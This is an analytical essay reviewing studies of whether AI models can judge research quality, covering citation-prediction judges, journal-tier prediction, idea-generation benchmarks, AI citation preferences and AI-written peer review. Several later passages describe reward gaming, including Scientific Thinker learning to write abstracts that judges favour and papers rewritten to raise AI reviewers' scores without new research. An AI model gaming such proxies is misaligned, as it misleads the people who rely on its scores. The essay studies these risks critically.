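| Test | Pairs | How far apart the papers were | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | At least 32 citations, and at least twice as many | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | At least 12 or 32 citations, depending on the field, and at least twice as many | 71.7% | 83.1% |
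| Biology preprints | 160 | At least 24 citations, and at least four times as many | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | One paper from the top tenth, one from the bottom tenth | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | At least 96 points, and at least twice as many | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without any special training. Its score differed by 1.1 points from that of a smaller model trained to predict citations, a gap that could easily be due to chance on 1,000 pairs. In computer science, GPT-5.4 led by 87.5 to 83.5 per cent. A strong general model can therefore predict citations about as well as a smaller one trained for the purpose.

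GPT-5.4 may have benefited from memorized information about the papers in the main test, which were at least a year old when it was released. The test on 2025 papers deals with this problem better. Tong and colleagues took the citation counts from a database snapshot of 22 July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. For 194 of the pairs, both papers came out between September and December 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 model, so the model's original training data could not have included information about them. On these pairs, the trained judge scored 81.4 per cent and the untrained version 69.6 per cent. However, the citation counts cover only a short period, and in the study of novelty by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, highly novel papers were still at a disadvantage this soon after publication.

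### Consistency as well as accuracy

Tong and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so flipping a coin would score about 25 per cent. Their smallest model scored 5.3 per cent before training, probably because it chose by position most of the time, which earns no credit. After training it scored 61.9 per cent, but much of that improvement may have come from no longer favouring a position rather than from better judgment of research.

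The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the best judge. Let *S* be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. It gets each remaining pair right in one order or neither, so its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, lies between *S* and *S* + (1 − *S*)/2. This range is 82.7 to 91.4 per cent for the trained judge and 69.7 to 84.9 per cent for the untrained version.

Because the two ranges overlap, training could have improved only the model's consistency. That is unlikely, since it would require the untrained model to have been wrong in both orders on no more than about 4 per cent of pairs. But some of the 13-point gain may still reflect greater consistency rather than better judgment.

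### Tests with matched authors and topics

Scientific Judge is never given authors' names, but its predictions could still depend on fame indirectly, for example if an abstract mentions a well-known system or an experiment that only a rich laboratory could afford. To check this, Tong and colleagues made 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came out in the same quarter and subcategory. They also made 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, using a program that measures how similar two abstracts are in meaning.

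Training improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, which is good evidence that they had learned more than which professors and broad topics attract citations. The smaller judge had gained 19.2 points on the main test, though, at least 7 more than on these controlled tests. Some of its gain on the main test may have come from the cues that the controls remove. In the professor test, smaller gaps in citations may also have made the pairs harder.

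Even papers matched perfectly on author and topic can differ in other ways. Of two papers by the same professor on the same topic, one might introduce a dataset and the other report a single experiment, and researchers tend to cite the dataset more. One abstract might also report a much stronger result than the other. A strong result is a legitimate sign of quality, but someone deciding whether to start the project doesn't have the result yet.

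### From citations to reviews and online attention

The judge also did well on two measures it had not trained on. One was ICLR review scores, where it reached 88.5 per cent. Reviewers read the papers and assess whether the work is sound, but the test was easy, so the result is weaker evidence that the judge learned quality than it appears. Tong and colleagues first discarded the half of each year's papers with the least confident reviewers and the half with the most disagreement. They then compared only papers from the top and bottom tenth by average score, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a 10-point scale.

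By the earlier estimate for NeurIPS, even a judge that knew the reviewers' shared view perfectly would match a committee's order for only about 78 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. A score of 88.5 per cent is possible here because the papers in each pair were so far apart. Clear writing or an obviously unfinished project may be enough to tell a paper in the top tenth from one in the bottom tenth.

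The score for online attention was nearly as high, at 86.3 per cent. It was based on ratings from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues note that these ratings measure attention, not scientific quality. They see success on both measures as a sign of transferable scientific judgment. Another explanation is that reviewers, authors and journalists all respond to a broad problem and a confident, readable abstract.

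The transfer to online attention may also require less generalization than it appears to. Tong and colleagues drew the papers for the attention test from the pool they had built for the citation test, which paired highly cited papers with much less cited ones. If the highly cited papers in that pool also received more online attention, a judge could do well on the attention test just by predicting citations.

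### Poor results on 38 papers

*TastyBench* reached a much less favorable conclusion about AI models. It started with 200 papers from January to March 2024 on reinforcement learning (training by reward, as with Scientific Judge) for language models, each with at least 20 citations. It kept the 38 that proposed new training algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months.

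The team gave the models only each paper's core idea, without the results, and had them compare ideas two at a time. It asked in one prompt which project a researcher should pursue, in another which project a researcher who cared only about citation speed should pursue, and in a third which paper had gathered citations faster. The team then used the choices to rank the ideas with Elo, the chess rating system, and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by citation speed.

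Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the papers' reception, whichever prompt the team used. Their training data went past March 2024, so they may have read about some of the papers, but they still did badly. The team concluded that the models did not have superhuman research taste. It did not conclude that their taste was worse than a human's, because it had not tested any people. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

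### Two larger citation datasets

Two larger projects put these results in context. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) trained a small neural network to predict citations from a paper's title, abstract and date. For papers from 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations after five years, which corresponds to picking the more cited of two random papers about 72 per cent of the time. For two-year citations of 62,555 later papers, the correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o without special training. The citation counts were not adjusted for field, so part of the network's score comes from learning that some fields collect more citations than others. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 98,000 recent AI papers for seven forecasting tasks, including predicting a paper's citations in its first 12 months. These papers averaged 5.6 citations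 in that time.

### Why the results differ

A lead of at least 32 citations is more than five times the average of 5.6, so Tong and colleagues mostly asked their judges to tell a highly cited paper from an ordinary one. Every paper in *TastyBench* had at least 20 citations, so the models had to rank successful papers against one another.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the logarithm of citations follows a bell curve and that a judge's predictions have a correlation of *r* with it. If two papers are *D* standard deviations apart, the judge picks the more cited one with probability

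Φ(*rD*/√(2(1 − *r*²)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Let *r* be 0.5, and let one standard deviation be a threefold difference in citations. A paper with 45 citations and a paper with 5 are then two standard deviations apart, and the judge picks correctly 79 per cent of the time. For papers with 60 and 40 citations, the same judge is right only 56 per cent of the time.

Removing the less cited papers also lowers the correlation. If papers with at least 20 citations are the top tenth of their field, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 across the whole field would have a correlation of only about 0.23 within that tenth. In a sample of 38 papers, the measured correlation could then fall anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5 by chance. *TastyBench* could therefore have found almost no correlation for a judge that would do well on Tong and colleagues' test. Comparing every possible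 pair wouldn't help much, because the 703 pairs would still come from 38 papers.

The models also had different information. In the tests by Tong and colleagues, they could usually read the results in the abstracts. *TastyBench* removed the results, and its further experiments suggest that this mattered. For 25 of the papers, it gave the models 300- to 400-word summaries with much more technical detail but still no results, and this did not help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read complete introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, the correlation was 0.525.

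If that figure came from the same 25 papers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.76, so the comparison is only suggestive. It does fit the idea that models can recognise a successful project from its reported results more easily than they can pick one in advance, and only picking in advance is research taste as defined here.

Special training doesn't explain the apparent conflict, since GPT-5.4 had none and did almost as well as Scientific Judge. The two studies are compatible, because models can separate widely cited papers from ordinary ones after reading their abstracts, and *TastyBench* is too small to show how well they can rank promising projects before the results are known.

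### Predictions a few months ahead

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on papers from ACL and NAACL, two conferences on language processing. For most models, they froze the available evidence in January 2025 and checked the outcomes that November. In the citation task, a model sees the titles, abstracts and author names of four papers from the same 2025 conference and predicts which will have the most citations. In other versions, it ranks the four or puts each one in a broad citation range.

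This horizon is even shorter than the 12 months in the example of papers A and B. Ye and colleagues excluded a third conference because it took place too close to the November deadline. They matched papers by conference and year so that none would benefit from earlier publication. But researchers often post a paper online before the conference, so one of the four may have had months longer to collect citations.

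Some models worked as agents, which could take a series of steps and use software tools. They could search files about papers from 2021 to 2024, including authors and citation counts, but had no internet access. This raised accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 points on average. The files could show which authors and topics had attracted citations before, but not whether a new method worked, so the improvement probably came from a better grasp of popularity and track records. Because a good track record is some evidence of quality, the improvement need not reflect popularity alone.

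Predicting awards was much harder. Models had to place each paper in one of four categories: Findings (the conference's secondary collection), the main programme, outstanding papers or best papers. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The best of 11 models scored 33.6 per cent on 122 papers from 2025. Taken alone, that score has an uncertainty range of about 25 to 42 per cent, and because it is the highest of 11, it is probably partly due to luck.

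Several models scored far below 25 per cent, and one got nothing right, but their judgment may not have been worse than a random guesser's. Of the 1,759 runs that Ye and colleagues examined across the tasks, 29 per cent reached the step limit before finishing, often because the agent kept repeating itself. Correct answers were sometimes uninformative too, since an AI model that reviewed the runs flagged luck or guessing in 43 per cent of the runs that produced them.

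Awards may also be nearly impossible for a model to predict, since the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 hardly agreed on which papers were outstanding.

### Editors and a key made by editors

Gong and colleagues scored predictions against journal prestige. For their most detailed test, they had a language model turn 120 management articles published after June 2025 into short pitches without results or names. Their own specialists had sorted 19 management journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. The task was to read a pitch and name the tier of the journal that published the article. Each tier had 30 pitches, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

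They fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers. The best of these put 59.2 per cent of the test pitches in the right tier. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1 per cent. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6 per cent by majority vote, not counting 31 pitches on which the vote was tied.

The untrained models look much better when they only have to say which of two pitches came from the higher tier:

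| Model | Right tier out of four | Right pitch out of two |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, untuned | 31.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untuned | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.2 scored 24 points below the fine-tuned model on the four-tier task but less than 6 points below it on pairs. Two other untuned models scored 74 and 76 per cent on pairs. The untuned models were evidently fairly good at predicting which of two pitches would end up in a better journal, but poor at judging where one tier ended and the next began.

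A judge could rank every pitch correctly and still score only 25 per cent by being one tier too generous. Limited pitches would be rated fair, fair ones strong and strong ones exceptional, so only the truly exceptional pitches would be in the right tier. Real models made similar mistakes. Six of the 11 never called any pitch limited, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of pitches in a single tier. Fine-tuning could fix this just by showing a model how often to use each label.

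Editors probably had the same difficulty. Their exact ratings agreed barely more than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.05, but agreement rose to 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Gong and colleagues conclude that the editors shared a rough sense of quality but put the boundaries in different places. Only models did the pairwise task, so nobody knows whether editors would have matched the 84.3 per cent.

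The editors did badly on a key made by editors, but the panel had only a paragraph to judge from. When editors make these decisions, they see the full paper, including its results, and can consult reviewers' reports. A modest idea with excellent data can therefore end up in a higher tier than a brilliant one with poor data. Authors also choose where to submit, so a good idea may never reach a top journal's editor.

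Noise from small panels is also part of the explanation, because each pitch had only about three expert ratings. But more votes would probably not have brought the editors close to 59 per cent, since 174 junior researchers, who supplied about 21 ratings per pitch, reached only 40.8 per cent by majority vote.

The fine-tuned model must have used information in the pitches that the editors did not, but that information need not have been about the quality of the ideas. The answer key counts *Strategic Management Journal* as exceptional and *Leadership Quarterly* as fair, so a model could score points by rating studies of corporate strategy above studies of leadership, without assessing either. The pitches can also reveal a study's method. One example mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners, a design that may be more common in some journals than others.

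Gong and colleagues argue that if surface cues were enough, models would do well without fine-tuning, since their training data probably already covers journal rankings. But a model can learn which journals are prestigious without learning how these specialists divided them into tiers, and it can learn from thousands of labelled examples which topics and styles go with each label. When the researchers gave untuned models lists of journals, the models matched pitches to types of journal by topic and style, so the researchers left that prompt out of their main comparison.

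Further tests also suggest that much of the learned pattern was local:

- **Other fields.** The models trained on management averaged only 32 to 38 per cent in seven other social sciences. Models trained separately for each field did much better, with top scores from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.
- **Older data.** A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on recent ones. It called too many pitches exceptional. Gong and colleagues think that standards had risen, but changes in popular topics could also have contributed.
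- **Shorter pitches.** When the researchers cut each pitch to two or three sentences, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent. A smaller version fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent, so it had depended heavily on detail or wording.

The psychology score is surprisingly high, with the right tier named 85.5 per cent of the time from a paragraph without results. That would be hard to achieve if noisy decisions about quality largely determined where an article appeared. It is easier to explain if journals in different tiers publish recognisably different kinds of article. Gong and colleagues suggest that psychology's standardised conventions made its tiers easier to learn.

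### Quality, fashion or both

Several findings suggest that the models have learned something about a paper's quality. Scientific Judge kept much of its advantage when author and topic were matched, and it predicted the scores of reviewers who had read the papers. Separate judges trained only on computer science also improved in other fields, with the 30-billion-parameter version rising from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent in physics. Knowing which computer science topics are popular should be little help in physics, so this judge must have learned something more general. It might recognise important problems or strong results, though it might also recognise polished abstracts.

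A judge trained on every field reached 81.2 per cent in physics. The extra 10 points could come from knowing what matters in physics or from knowing which topics physicists are currently citing. They could also come from more training, since the full dataset was almost ten times as large.

The results for longer horizons are also mildly encouraging. Li and Jacobson found that their network predicted citations after five years better than citations after one, which they attribute to early counts being noisier. If the network had learned only which topics were briefly popular, its predictions should have become worse over time. But popularity can last five years, especially if early citations lead to later ones.

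Other findings suggest that the models learned what is in fashion. Scientific Judge predicted online attention almost as well as it predicted review scores. Agents in *Proof of Time* improved when they could look up past citation counts. The journal-tier models lost most of their skill outside their own field, as one would expect if they had learned that field's customs.

An experiment in *MIRAI* also suggests that models learn to predict what is fashionable, or at least a narrow kind of quality. Li and Jacobson had a language model write research proposals in batches of 32 and used their network to pick the one with the highest predicted impact from each batch. GPT-5.4 then rated the chosen proposals, and others produced without this selection, on a 10-point scale. The chosen proposals scored 0.82 points higher for significance and 0.24 points higher for clarity, but no better for novelty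 or technical soundness. These ratings are weak evidence because they come from one model and nobody has tried the ideas, but they suggest that a system can learn to predict impact without learning to prefer sounder work.

The headline scores, including the 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, fit both explanations. A judge that had learned lasting signs of quality should do well on new papers, but so should one that had learned which topics are popular, since these rarely change completely within a year. The judge's explanations don't show which of the two it learned either. In one published example, it correctly chose a new training algorithm over a method for generating practice data, partly because algorithms stay useful while ways of preparing data change quickly. That is a sensible reason to expect wider use, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm does what its inventors claim.

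Scientific Judge could have scored 83.1 per cent by judging quality alone only if the more cited paper was also the better one in at least 83.1 per cent of the pairs. Nobody has measured that share for these papers. It may be high, because the gaps in citations were large and people who use a method often find out whether it works. In the psychology data, though, a finding with ten times as many citations as another had only a 54 per cent chance of being the one that replicated. If citations were nearly as unreliable here, many of Scientific Judge's correct answers must have come from predicting that the weaker paper would be cited more.

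## What these measures reward in an AI researcher

When a score only describes a model, mistakes in the answer key mislead whoever reads the score. They do more damage once developers use the score to choose or train a model, because the model then learns to repeat them.

### An index made from citations and journal rankings

In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (October 2026) tested ten leading models on 300 papers from six fields, including physics, medicine and finance. The models had to estimate each paper's score on an "Academic Taste Index", which combines seven measures.

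| Measure | What it uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Number of citations received | 29.5% |
| Journal impact | Impact factor and journal rankings | 15.3% |
| Conceptual innovation | Concepts and topics in the paper | 12.9% |
| Knowledge breadth | Number and variety of references | 11.8% |
| Semantic novelty | Distance in meaning from earlier papers | 11.6% |
| Team collaboration | Number of authors and countries | 10.1% |
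| Disruptiveness | How far the paper breaks with the work it builds on | 8.9% |

Gao and colleagues chose the weights using 998 papers on quantum physics. They trained one set of statistical models to predict a paper's citations from the other six measures, and another to predict its journal's standing. A measure received a large weight if it helped with these predictions. Team collaboration contributed only 4.2 per cent to the citation predictions but 21.7 per cent to the journal predictions, so it received more weight than disruptiveness.

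Citations and journal standing therefore make up 45 per cent of the index directly, and they also determine the weights of everything else. The procedure included no check of whether highly weighted features correlate with correct or useful research. It is also weak by its own standard, because the weight for citations, the largest of the seven, comes from the journal predictions, which explained only 17 per cent of the variation in journal standing.

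A 1998 paper on cooling trapped atoms shows the effect. It has an index score of 46.4, with 79 out of 100 for disruptiveness and 14 for team collaboration. If the same paper had listed enough authors from enough countries to score 90 for collaboration, its total would have risen by 7.7 points, more than the 7.1 points its disruptiveness contributes.

The models generally did best when they could use database tools that returned citation counts, journal names and authors' countries. On a 100-point accuracy scale, four of the ten scored roughly 20–33 without the tools and 47–52 with them. With or without tools, the models' estimates of conceptual innovation, semantic novelty and disruptiveness were almost uncorrelated with the index. A developer who chose a model by this benchmark would therefore favour one that is good at looking up a paper's record. That skill is of little use for judging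 an untried idea, yet Gao and colleagues recommend the benchmark as a foundation for systems that rank research ideas. They acknowledge that they assume, without having tested it, that weights from quantum physics apply to other fields, and they suggest adding experts' judgments.

### Ideas that compete for the judge's approval

A score has more influence when it is the reward in training. Tong and colleagues used a small version of their citation judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes research ideas. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

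Four ideas make six pairwise comparisons. If the judge ranks the ideas consistently, they win three, two, one and none, and their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The top-ranked idea gets the full reward even if all four are unsound, because the reward depends only on how an idea compares with the others in its group.

The larger Thinker won 81.5 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version, based on votes by three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The smaller Thinker won 76.5 per cent. Against ideas from the three voting models, the larger Thinker won 54.2 per cent on average, up from 30.3 per cent before training.

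Tong and colleagues ran a control experiment that suggests how much of the improvement came from citations. They repeated the training, but used as the judge the ordinary language model from which they had built the citation judge.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Win rate, starting papers from January to July 2025 | Win rate, starting papers from August to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
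| Same model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The ordinary judge alone produced 62 to 73 per cent of the gain above that level, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing which papers get cited. The Thinker may have partly learned to write abstracts that language models rate highly, and language models also judged whether it had improved. Nobody has carried out the ideas, and doing so might reduce their advantage. *IdeaTaste* cites work by Si and colleagues in which AI-written ideas at first had an advantage over human ones, but the gap narrowed once researchers had tried them.

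This reward favours attractive extensions of already popular papers. It gives the Thinker little reason to propose checking whether a popular result is true, since failed replications attract few citations. The most valuable follow-up to the lie detector in the invented paper A might be to test whether it reacts to lies or only to certain phrasings, but extending it to ten more languages could easily be expected to attract more citations.

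Hullman explains this risk with a standard result from economics. When an employer can observe only part of a job and rewards that part, workers sensibly shift effort to it from the rest of the job. A human researcher who chases citations may still be held back by curiosity or by embarrassment about a wrong result. An AI system rewarded only for predicted citations has these restraints only if they survive from its earlier training.

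### Proposals compared with what researchers did next

*IdeaTaste* compares AI proposals with papers that people actually wrote, instead of using predicted citations. It covers machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. AI agents searched literature that ended in 2025 and had 20 steps to find sources and write a proposal. The agents used six models and produced more than 90,000 proposals in total. The comparison set contains 1,136 to 5,188 papers from 2026 for each area.

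A language model summarises each idea in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another language model checks which parts of a 2026 paper also appear in any of the five most similar proposals, and rarer matches count for more. Of the 2026 papers on machine learning systems, 28 per cent shared a problem with a similar 2026 paper but only 4 per cent shared an approach, so a matching approach counts about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

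Human researchers don't often duplicate one another either. By this measure, the 2026 papers in each area covered only 11 to 14 per cent of one another's ideas. The AI proposals reached 18 per cent of the human level on ideas and 26 per cent on choice of literature. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals raised the matching scores only slightly.

The agents found the field's problems much more often than its solutions. For example, mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their component networks, or "experts", for each token, and fetching experts from slower memory causes delays. A 2026 paper retrained the part of the model that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal used the same idea. Another left the model unchanged and predicted which experts it would need, so that the system could fetch them early. The benchmark gives the second proposal no credit for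 its approach, although either method might work better.

To find out whether the unmatched proposals were bad or merely different, *IdeaTaste* asked 11 reviewers to assess 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Each document received two reviews. The proposals averaged 38.5 out of 100 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was only 4 points on presentation but 20 on expected success. Reviewers labelled 86 per cent of the proposals and 39 per cent of the papers as AI-written, and these suspicions may have affected their ratings.

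### Does matching the field mean better ideas?

Half of the reviewed proposals matched a 2026 paper and half had no human counterpart. Reviewers scored the matched proposals 54.2 for expected success and the unmatched ones 46.6. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities.

This evidence is modest. If individual ratings typically varied by about 25 points, a gap of 7.6 points between two groups of 96 reviews would be only about two standard errors. The two groups' overall ratings were also almost identical, at 39.2 and 37.9.

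A comparison between models suggests the opposite. The table shows each model's idea matching, averaged over the four areas, when agents could read one another's proposals. The ratings come from the blind review of 16 proposals from each model.

| Source | Match with 2026 ideas | Reviewers' overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
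| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| Human papers from 2026 | 12.3% | 49.5 |

The six models' ranking by matches is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by quality. Llama 4 Scout came first in matching and last in the review, with 13.5 out of 100 for soundness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the fewest ideas, but reviewers rated its proposals slightly above the human papers for soundness. Leaked answers don't explain Llama's success at matching, because its training data ended before 2026.

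This may be because vague proposals match more easily. A proposal to "make code generation more reliable" shares a problem and a motivation with many papers, even if it contains no workable plan. Whatever the reason, a developer who picked the model with the most matches would have picked the one with the worst proposals. A match may still be mild evidence in favour of one proposal over another from the same model.

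The reviewers also belong to the field whose taste is in question. When they rate a proposal's chance of success, they are forecasting, and they may underrate an approach because nobody they know uses it. They rated human papers with no AI counterpart higher for expected success than matched ones (72.4 against 69.0), but those papers may still have resembled other human work, so this doesn't show that the reviewers were fair to unfamiliar ideas. Researchers would have to carry out the unmatched proposals to learn which were bad and which were only unfamiliar.

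### When AI systems choose what to cite

Citations, acceptance decisions and adoption have so far mostly reflected human choices. As AI systems draft papers and select the references, an AI judge that predicts citations will increasingly be scored on whether it matches the preferences of systems much like itself.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured those preferences with 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They showed 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random sets of 30 papers and asked each to write a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the author names were invented, the dates were altered, and citation counts and journal names were left out, which removed the usual sources of cumulative advantage.

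The models still tended to cite the same papers. The most cited tenth of papers received 23 to 30 per cent of each model's citations, compared with 15.6 per cent under random choice. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. A single shared pattern accounted for 68 to 73 per cent of the differences in how often the models cited each paper. The models tended to cite papers on core methods more often than applied ones, such as one on detecting objects in three dimensions.

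To check that the content was responsible for the preferences, the researchers moved titles and abstracts between records and left everything else in place. The preferences moved with the text. They hardly changed when other models paraphrased the abstracts without changing their meaning.

Eight human experts chose from some of the same sets, and their combined choices looked random. This is limited evidence of healthy human diversity, because one person completed 41 of the 53 sets, and an expert whose choices follow no stable pattern is not obviously showing good judgment. The models' shared preference could be sound, since papers on core methods may be more relevant to a general review. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models absorbed the field's citation habits or arrived at a similar idea of what a citable paper looks like.

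Combining models helped less than one might hope. Splitting the work evenly among all 11 models removed 28 per cent of the excess overlap between reference lists. The best combination removed about 45 per cent, mainly because it used only the three models with the weakest preferences. The best single model removed 40 per cent.

Even a modest share of AI-chosen citations can change which paper a test counts as the better one. Suppose people cite paper B 60 times and paper A 40 times, while every AI system prefers paper A. After AI systems add 21 citations, paper A leads by 61 to 60, although AI systems chose only 17 per cent of the total. A judge built on a similar model would now be marked correct for choosing paper A, so its accuracy would rise without any improvement in its judgment.

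In a further experiment, eight of the models wrote papers that were added to the collection and could be cited. After 11 rounds, the original papers made up 8 per cent of the collection and received 15.6 per cent of the citations. The correlation between the models' citation preferences was 0.68 for the original papers but only 0.20 for the AI-written ones, so their shared taste did not simply carry over to the new papers. But citations did not make a paper easier to find in this experiment, whereas they do in real literature searches.

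### AI-written reviews

AI systems are also entering the peer review process that decides which papers are accepted. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. A detection program had classified 21 per cent of them as AI-generated. When they had AI agents review 60 of the papers, the agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores.

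Researchers gave a language model each paper and its AI review and told it to rewrite the paper. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, although nobody had done any new research. The rewritten papers also became more alike. A system rewarded for acceptance by such reviewers could learn to raise its scores in the same way, and no conference rule forbids authors from using AI to improve their writing.

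AI reviewers may also favour AI-written work. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they gave papers written by language models higher scores than papers written by people. Human judges compared 15 pairs with especially large score gaps and preferred the human paper in 56.7 per cent of cases and the AI paper in 33.3 per cent. Fifteen extreme pairs can't show how common such disagreements are. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites a separate finding by Zhu and colleagues that AI reviewers inflate the scores of weaker papers.

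The effect on real decisions is less clear. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared about 9,000 AI-written ICLR reviews with as many human ones. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The AI-written reviews also mentioned different strengths and weaknesses. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may be more generous or may have reviewed better papers.

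Kim and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised experiment at ICML 2026. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organisers assigned a random tenth to reviewers who were not allowed to use language models at all. Papers averaged 3.31 out of 6 with the ban and 3.32 without it, and the acceptance rates were 27.0 and 26.5 per cent respectively.

However, reviewers often ignored the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. A detection program classified 59 per cent of a sample of reviews for the reassigned papers as human-written, compared with 37 per cent for papers without the ban. Because the ban changed only about a fifth of the reviews, the experiment would show only about a fifth of any effect that AI-written reviews have. By this rough calculation, AI-written reviews are unlikely to raise scores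 by much more than a quarter of a point on average. They could still change which papers are accepted, because higher scores for some kinds of paper could offset lower scores for others and leave the average unchanged.

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not use AI-written reviews until AI reviewers preserve a range of views and resist this kind of gaming. Hullman replies that any reviewer that relies on proxies for quality can be gamed, because quality does not reduce to a few stable signs. On that view, developers should work out in advance how authors will adapt to each proxy and decide which side effects they can tolerate. The same applies to AI researchers in training, which may find such adaptations much faster than human authors do.

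### Why a field needs researchers who differ

A shared taste can hold back a field, even when the taste is good. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) considers how chemists in the 1780s moved from the phlogiston theory, in which burning releases a substance, to Lavoisier's theory that burning consumes oxygen. He suggests that if they had all responded rationally to the same evidence, nearly all of them would have switched soon after noon on 23 April 1787. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, an essay on Kitcher's argument, explains that each chemist would be right to believe the theory with slightly better support, but a community seeking the truth should not put all its effort into that theory.

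Suppose that 100 teams are trying to detect lies in language models, and exactly one of two approaches can work. Based on the evidence, there is a 60 per cent chance that the right approach is reading the model's internal activity and a 40 per cent chance that it is repeated questioning. Each team on the right approach has an independent 5 per cent chance of success. If all 100 teams choose the better-supported approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 60 per cent. If they split evenly, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The best split puts 54 teams on internal activity and 46 on questioning.

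Human ambition can help to divide researchers among competing approaches. Kitcher argued that a scientist who wants credit may choose the less popular approach because fewer rivals are working on it. The philosopher Michael Strevens later argued that the custom of crediting whoever makes a discovery first encourages a useful division of labour. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of these and later models, finds that many of the benefits come from differences among researchers.

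Scientific Thinker's reward gives the model no incentive to avoid crowded projects. The judge compares ideas two at a time and ignores how many other copies of the model have proposed the same thing. If two of the four ideas in a group are identical and better than the rest, both beat the other two, so one gets the full reward and the other gets two-thirds of it. Thousands of copies could therefore learn to propose the same promising project, whereas a human researcher would notice that many others were already pursuing it.

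Developers can correct some of this by giving copies different assignments. In *IdeaTaste*, 300 agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose their own topics and scored 13 to 19 per cent for diversity of ideas, while human papers scored 84 to 88 per cent. Agents running K2 Horizon, with assigned topics and access to one another's work, scored 78 to 85 per cent. A laboratory could assign 46 of its 100 copies to work on repeated questioning.

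Assignments can vary what the copies work on, but the copies may still judge the results the same way. *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019) describes Kitcher's kind of diversity as different theories or methods applied to one problem. It contrasts this with the accounts of Helen Longino and Sandra Harding, who focused on differences in researchers' values and social positions. Two copies of a model can follow different methods, but they had the same training, so an assumption that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

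Using models from several companies may not solve this either. If each pair of *k* judges has a correlation of *r*, averaging their opinions reduces random variation only as much as averaging *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges would. The 11 models in the citation experiment had an average correlation of 0.65, so they were equivalent to about one and a half independent judges. That figure understates their value if they agreed because they all recognised the better papers. If they agreed because of a shared bias, asking all 11 would make a laboratory more confident but give it little extra information.

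### The case for agreeing with the field

Agreement with a competent field is usually a virtue. A newcomer who disagrees with experienced researchers is more often wrong than right. In *IdeaTaste*, the human papers matched one another far more than the AI proposals matched them, and reviewers rated the human papers highest overall. People can also supervise a model more easily if it judges research as they do. In alignment research, where few experiments settle an argument quickly, a model with unusual taste could waste a lot of work before anyone was sure it was mistaken.

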